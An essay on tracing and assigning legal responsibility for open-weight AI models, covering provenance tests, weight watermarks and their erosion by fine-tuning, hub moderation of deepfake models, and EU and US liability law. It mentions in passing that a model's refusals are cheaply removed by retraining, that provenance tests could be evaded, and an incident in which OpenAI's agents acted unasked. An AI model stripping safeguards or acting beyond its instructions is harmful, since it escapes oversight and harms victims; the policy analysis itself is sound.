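An investigator who can use a suspicious chatbot but can't download it has to compare its answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches their test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another.

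In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model is related to an original model. From 3,000 questions, they choose 40 that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. If the suspect makes the same mistakes, it probably comes from the same family. In a trial on 770 pairs of models, with the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would match by mistake, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs.

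Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4% in the same trial. Much of the difference arose because many of the original models received the questions as plain text, while their chatbot descendants received them as chat messages. When every model received plain text, the best older method found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%. A test's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on a service whose instructions and settings the investigator can't see.

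A 1% false-match rate matters more when there are many candidates. If police compared a harmful chatbot with 200 possible base models, only one of which was the real parent, they should expect about two false matches. Stemma would also miss the real parent about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation. Their trial also didn't include anyone trying to evade the test, for example by recognising the questions and changing the answers.

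None of these methods helps with a chatbot that someone runs only at home, because investigators can't send it prompts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that starts from text the chatbot produced. Models retain more from the later parts of their training, so text that overlaps more with examples from late in a model's training may have come from that model or a derivative. The test requires the order of the training examples, which most developers keep private. Even a clear result would identify the model but not the person who used it.

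### Marks on models and their output

Developers can also plant a mark in a model in advance, such as a secret question to which only that model and its descendants give a particular answer. Ordinary changes to the model can remove the mark. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased one such mark and made another unreliable. The paper's own method survived, but others have not yet attacked it as thoroughly as they attack published safeguards.

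A watermark in a model's text output is usually a slight preference for certain words, which readers don't notice but a detector can measure. A company that runs a closed model can add the watermark on its own servers, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the software that chooses the words and can switch the watermark off.

Researchers have therefore tried to train the preference into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists four common changes that such a watermark has to survive: quantising, removing parts of the model, merging it with another, and fine-tuning. In *OpenStamp* (2026), every watermark tested became harder to detect as fine-tuning continued, although the paper's own method lasted best. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that survives merging better but does not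 address the other three changes.

Even a perfect watermark wouldn't identify the user, because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark. Developers could put a different mark in each copy, but they would have to register every downloader, and any downloader could still share their copy with others.

### How users found Kimi inside Cursor

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model. Users soon noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

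In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through the host Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The problem was that customers hadn't known what they were using. Cursor later described the Kimi base in a technical paper and followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

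The users succeeded because Cursor had left clues, which a more careful company could have removed. Identifying the base model may also do little to establish who is responsible for harm. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. If Composer 2 had caused harm, a provenance test could have linked it to Kimi but couldn't have shown which company's training was at fault.

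### What hubs forbid and remove

Each hub sets its own rules about which models it will store. Hugging Face forbids models that depict identifiable people without their consent, and content that enables harassment or sexual exploitation. Civitai's rules used to focus on what visitors could see on the site. Hawkins and colleagues point out that someone could upload a model that made sexual images of a real woman without strictly breaking those rules, as long as the sample pictures weren't explicit.

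Hubs rely heavily on users to report models that break the rules, and disputes as public as the one over GPT-4chan are rare. Civitai said it checked some models by hand before publishing them, but according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, it seemed to do so only when uploaders tagged a model as depicting a real person or a minor. People who make abuse material are unlikely to add those tags.

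In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It had just lost its card processor and told users it needed the ban to keep negotiating with possible replacements.

About 5,000 of the deepfake models then turned up on Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). They appeared to break Hugging Face's rules too. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues also found a website that archives Civitai's models specifically to evade moderation. They argue that hubs worsen the harm if they don't actively look for and remove such models.

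The ban probably still had some effect. The 5,000 models amount to about a seventh of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier, though the comparison is rough because others may have moved elsewhere or survived on private computers. But people looking for a model of a particular person now have to search harder, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when they can't prevent it.

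Hubs could use fingerprints to catch removed models that people upload again. Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month when Horwitz and colleagues wrote. If each scan takes two minutes, five computers running around the clock could scan them all. But the tool from Bin Adil and Aamir handles language models, so a hub would need another tool for the image adapters people use to make deepfakes. Moderators would also have to compare each upload with the models they had already removed, because a match with a popular base model doesn't mean the upload is harmful.

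### What hosts and payment companies know

Hosts can identify users more easily than hubs can. A host that records which model answered each request, and for which account, can connect a harmful answer to a customer. Hugging Face could in principle have done this with the malware that Ukraine reported in 2025, because the malware used Hugging Face's online service. The account might still lead only to a stolen identity.

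Payment companies may know who is behind an account and can cut off a business that ignores abuse, as Civitai's experience shows. They have much less influence over a free archive run by volunteers, and none over someone who already has the model file and runs it at home.

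## Who is legally responsible after release?

Even when investigators can identify everyone who handled a harmful model, a court or regulator still has to decide who should be held responsible for the harm. The developer's responsibility is the hardest to decide. Some people think the developer should be responsible for any misuse it could have foreseen, even though it no longer controls the copies. Others think only the person who misuses a model should be responsible.

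The case for holding the developer liable begins with its choice to publish the model. It probably knew how cheaply people could remove the model's refusals, and nobody can reverse the release. The person who did the harm is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. If the developer owes nothing either, victims bear the cost of a release that may have earned it a lot of money. Courts already hold some people liable for other people's crimes. For example, a company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed can't easily avoid liability by blaming the thief, because the risk of theft is the reason to lock the shed.

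The argument against holding the developer liable is that the same model can write malware or ordinary software, and the user decides which. A developer that releases a model openly can't ban users who misuse it or charge enough to cover the risk. One release may also lead to thousands of derivatives over many years, so an insurer would struggle to price that risk. If being careful barely reduces a company's chance of being sued, liability mostly gives it a reason not to release models openly.

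The developer can't control a model after releasing it, which is a good reason not to hold it liable for every harm that follows. But that doesn't excuse it from testing the model and taking sensible precautions before release.

The newest laws mostly regulate what developers do before and around release. Compensation for victims still depends on older, more general rules, which courts have hardly begun to apply to open models. Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a frontier open-weight model that later enables a large attack.

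### What the EU's AI Act asks of open developers

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of these duties, and a related article exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Does it apply to a qualifying open-source model? |
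|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

The reason for the last two rows is in Recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Publishing a model's weights and design reveals a good deal about the model, but little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

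The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The developer of such a model has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights, because transparency is a reason to excuse it from transparency paperwork but doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is to multiply the model's active weights by the tokens of training text, then by six. By that rule, a model with 55 billion active weights, like Amazon's Ergo, would reach the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model isn't among the most capable.

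According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last two duties are poorly suited to open-weight models, because a developer may never hear about an incident involving a private copy, and protecting the weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

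Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules, a provider can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. This makes particular sense for open models, because anyone who retrains them may remove the safeguards.

### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the provider must make the weights, the design and instructions for use public. The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

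- research or non-commercial use only
- a ban on passing the model on
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences pass the European Commission's test for open-source licences. Meta's old Llama licence, with its limit of 700 million monthly users, would fail. The terms of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, which require large hosts to sign a separate agreement, would probably fail too. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate to the risk and don't unfairly single out groups of users.

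The provider also must not make money from access to the model. *Recital 103* extends this condition to selling support connected with the model, though putting a model on an open hub doesn't by itself count as making money from it. The guidelines, however, let a company sell optional services alongside a free model, so Alibaba could sell hosted access to a small Qwen model and still use the exemption when it publishes the weights under Apache 2.0.

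The exemption therefore mainly helps the makers of smaller models with permissive licences. People who publish free tools other than general-purpose models get more relief, because under the European Commission's *Recital 89* they shouldn't have to meet the requirements that apply along the AI supply chain.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the change used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

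If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, someone who modifies the model becomes a provider once the modification takes more than a third of that, or 10^25 operations. Ten hours of fine-tuning on one high-end chip takes perhaps 1.4 × 10^19 operations, about 1/700,000 of the threshold. If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

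Few modifiers reach the threshold, but Cursor probably did with Composer 2. If only a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier takes on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

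Computing power is a reasonable guide to how much a model's abilities have changed, but it poorly reflects how much more dangerous the model has become, because someone can remove a model's refusals with very little computing power. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider, but its guidelines suggest that this would be exceptional.

The Commission shifts responsibility away from the original developer after a very large modification, partly because that developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the new risks. But a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. The Commission's reasoning therefore suggests that the original developer should consider this in its own risk assessment, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

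The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to recall a model, although a recall can't reach private copies. The developer that uploads a model to the hub is its provider, not the hub itself. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider.

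### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Fines go to the authorities, so a victim seeking compensation needs another law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

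Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open and Ergo all came out before that date, so claims about them fall under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product.

The new directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A student who shares a model for free should be exempt, and a non-profit such as EleutherAI generally should be too. Putting a file on an open hub doesn't count as commercial by itself. But a free product can still count as commercial, and the directive gives the example of goods that a company hands out in a sponsorship campaign.

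The clearer it is that a company gave a model away to sell something else, the weaker its claim that the release took place outside commercial activity. Amazon released Ergo while selling the cloud computing to run it, and Nvidia admits that its open models are not charity. A court could still decide that a free download is separate from the business it helps. Companies with restrictive licences have a harder case to make, because the directive describes free software as software that people can freely use, change and pass on.

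It is also unclear whether a file of weights alone counts as software. The directive excludes "information", including the mere source code of a program. Weights do nothing until other software runs them, so they somewhat resemble source code, but they determine almost everything the finished product does.

Even a company covered by the directive is not liable unless its product is defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child using a product as children can be expected to. Deliberate crime is far from these examples. Developers will argue that a general-purpose model, like a kitchen knife, isn't defective just because someone can use it to hurt people. Victims will reply that a frontier model with no working protection against requests for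 a weapon is more like a medicine bottle without a child-proof cap.

If the product is defective, a criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw.

### Does an open licence count as consent?

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably appeared after it put the product on the market. This defence is not available for certain later changes within the manufacturer's control, including a substantial modification. The directive defines control to include changes by other people that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A developer whose model was safe until a stranger removed its refusals may therefore lose the defence if it authorised or consented to that change.

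An open licence expressly authorises everyone to change the model, so a literal reading of the directive might leave the developer responsible for substantial changes it never saw. Developers can point to a passage in the preamble under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component just by making it technically possible or not forbidding it. That passage helps them only partly, because an open licence gives explicit permission.

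I expect courts to resist the literal reading, since it would make open developers more responsible for other people's changes than companies that ban changes. But no court has ruled on the question yet, and a cautious company's lawyers would have to take the risk seriously.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product can also be held liable as if they were its manufacturer, but only if they supply the modified product commercially. Where product-safety law gives no other test, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it in its risk assessment and it makes the product more dangerous. A developer whose risk assessment covers the removal of a model's refusals could therefore make it harder to hold the person who removes them liable.

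### The ban on "nudification" systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the ban does not exempt free and open-source systems.

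A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it "without requiring significant technical modification." ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools in one stroke* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

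For open image models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Training a new version to depict one woman may count, but adding a ready-made file from a hub probably shouldn't, because it takes only a few clicks. The ban also applies to systems, so a developer might argue that it published only a model, and that whoever added the software to run it made the system.

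The ban doesn't apply to a private person who makes such images, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. That person may still be breaking national criminal law. Enforcement may be slow. When the European Parliament voted in June 2026, only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban, according to ComplexDiscovery.

### One harmful copy and five parties

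Suppose in January 2027 a company releases a systemic-risk model under Apache 2.0. A hobbyist removes its refusals and shares the modified version for free. A host in the Netherlands sells access to that version, and a German firm uses it in a coding assistant. One of the firm's customers uses the assistant to write malware that wipes a family's photographs and a bakery's accounts.

| Party | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Ordinary negligence law |
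|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All the systemic-risk duties | Possibly liable, if the release was commercial and the model defective | Possibly liable, with no precedent |
| Hobbyist | Probably none | None, because the upload wasn't commercial | Possibly liable, if anyone can find them |
| Host | Few, if it only runs the model | Possibly liable, as a manufacturer or distributor | Possibly liable, especially if it ignored a warning |
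| Firm | Duties for its product, such as telling users they are dealing with AI | Liable if the assistant was defective | Liable if careless |
| User | None for private use | None | Liable, and probably guilty of a crime |

The user is clearly responsible, but may have no money or may have paid with a stolen card. The family's best remaining claim is against the firm, which chose a version without refusals and sold a product based on it. The firm can't escape liability by blaming the hobbyist, because when a manufacturer builds non-commercial free software into a product, the directive holds the manufacturer liable for the software's defects, not the software's author. The firm would still argue that the assistant worked as a coding tool should and that only the user did wrong.

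The host's position is less certain. If it offers the modified model under its own name, a court might treat it as a manufacturer. If it counts as a distributor and no responsible company in the EU can be found, the victim can ask it to name such a company or its own supplier. The host can become liable if it doesn't do this within a month. A host that serves anonymous uploads might not be able to name either, which gives hosts a reason to find out where their models come from.

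If several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover some of it from the others. No contract can take away the family's rights, so the disclaimer in the Apache licence wouldn't protect the developer from their claim.

The bakery can't use the directive, because it compensates people, not companies, and doesn't cover data used for work. The bakery would have to sue under national law and usually prove that someone was careless. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made such claims easier.

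The family is nearly as badly off if no host or firm is involved, as when the user runs the hobbyist's version at home. The user may be impossible to trace, the hobbyist is outside the directive, and the developer can argue that its model was safe when released. If a court agrees and finds no negligence, nobody who can pay owes the family compensation. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for cases like this, but doesn't require them to.

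### American state laws

California came close to making developers legally responsible for derivatives of their models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to make harm traceable to the model as far as they reasonably could. The attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

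Under California's bill, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a derivative until someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would then have become the developer of a new model. Because the operations cutoff was fixed, it would have been 30% of the original computing power for a model that only just met the bill's threshold, close to the EU's one third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much.

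The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. After critics objected that nobody could do this for an open model, the bill's supporters narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The duty of reasonable care still applied to copies outside that control. A developer that released a model openly would have had to consider what strangers might do with the weights, but it would not automatically have been liable if one of them did harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

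A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Letting other people copy or modify a model counts as releasing it, so open weights are covered. Fines can reach $1 million, but the law gives victims no new right to sue. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model uses far too little computing power to have any duties under the law.

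New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped some open releases. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

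Victims in both states therefore still depend mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Under these rules, a careless defendant can be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime, especially if that crime was the foreseeable danger. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty, was careless and thereby caused the harm. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously.

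### Federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. For open developers, its most important feature would be the power to block a model, though a blocking order would achieve much less after publication.
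- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would suit open weights better than a power to act later, because the government would decide while it could still prevent the release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

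The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act seems to fit an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked them to do. It fits less well when a criminal deliberately uses a downloaded model to do harm, because the user intended the harm. The hardest case would be an open model that someone else retrains and that then goes out of control on their computer. Congress would have to decide whether the original developer is still liable.

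### What a licence can enforce

A developer can try to control misuse through its licence. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it to converse and answer questions about military matters, and hoped to use it for intelligence work. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its rules.

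When Chinese army researchers used Llama despite its licence's ban on military use, Meta could do little more than say that they had broken its terms. It could have sued, but a Chinese court was unlikely to order the researchers to delete the model, and no court could have checked that every copy was gone. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta could choose whether to enforce or waive the ban, which gave no rights to anyone a military user might harm.

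Licences work much better against companies with assets and a reputation to protect. If a large cloud company sold access to Kimi K3 without an agreement, Moonshot would know whom to sue and could show how much money it had lost. American courts have let open-source developers sue for copyright infringement when someone ignored the conditions of a licence. A model developer could do the same only if copyright covers weights. It could instead sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had accepted the terms.

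Licences protect a developer's revenue better than they protect the public. People who intend to build weapons are the least likely to obey a licence that bans it. The ban still gives the developer grounds to act against a host that knowingly serves prohibited customers, and evidence that the developer didn't approve of the use. Some licences, including Llama's, also require the user to cover the developer's costs if a third party sues over that use. The developer may be able to recover those costs from a bank, but is unlikely to recover them from an anonymous hobbyist.

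### Would liability bring more care or end open release?

Critics of developer liability say it would end open release, while supporters say it would make developers careful. Either could happen, depending on the liability rule. Suppose a free model would bring its developer $3 million and everyone else $50 million in benefits, but would cause $10 million of harm on average without precautions. Filtering the training data would cost $2 million and reduce the average harm to $4 million.

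| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's gain | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Releases without filtering | $3 million | $43 million |
| Liable only if careless | Filters, then releases | $1 million | $47 million |
| Liable for all harm | Keeps the model private | Nothing | Nothing |

If the developer were liable for all harm, it would pay $2 million for filtering and $4 million in damages to gain $3 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Society would lose a model well worth having, because the developer would bear all the costs and receive few of the benefits. A closed developer can pass some of these costs on to its customers. Liability only for carelessness avoids this problem, but it leaves victims to bear the remaining $4 million of harm and relies on courts to decide what counts as careful.

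It is hard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care when safeguards are so new. A court could look at whether the developer had retrained the model to test what an attacker could do, whether it had filtered out dangerous material, and whether similar models were already available. Clear minimum standards would help honest developers as much as victims. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks testing requirements based on what a model can do are easier to justify in law than those based on whether it is open.

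Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent harms larger than they can pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion releases a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose at most what it owns, so its expected loss is only $5 million. A $20 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but the company's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so the company probably wouldn't take it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that this is one of the main reasons to regulate dangerous activities in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate harms, but few insurers would cover $100 billion.

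There is little direct evidence of how open developers respond to such rules. The AI Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral, Meta and Amazon have released large open-weight models since then. This suggests that duties to test and document don't end open release, although fines became possible only in August 2026 and some of these companies may not have complied fully. The releases are weak evidence of how developers would respond to liability for harm, which could cost a company far more than documentation.

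Legal privileges for open models may not change developers' choices much either. Qiu and colleagues model a rule like the EU's as a cost that a developer avoids if its model is open enough. The effect of a higher cost or a stricter definition of openness depends on how good the model already is. A strong model can earn a lot while closed, so a modest saving on paperwork is unlikely to persuade its developer to release it openly.

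The new directive should provide better evidence of whether European liability deters open release or encourages care. If it deters release, companies will probably start to exclude the EU from their licences, move releases into non-profits, or publish weights later in the EU than elsewhere. If it encourages care, companies are likely to publish more tests of what an attacker can do with their models, and large hosts are likely to stop serving versions whose makers they can't identify.
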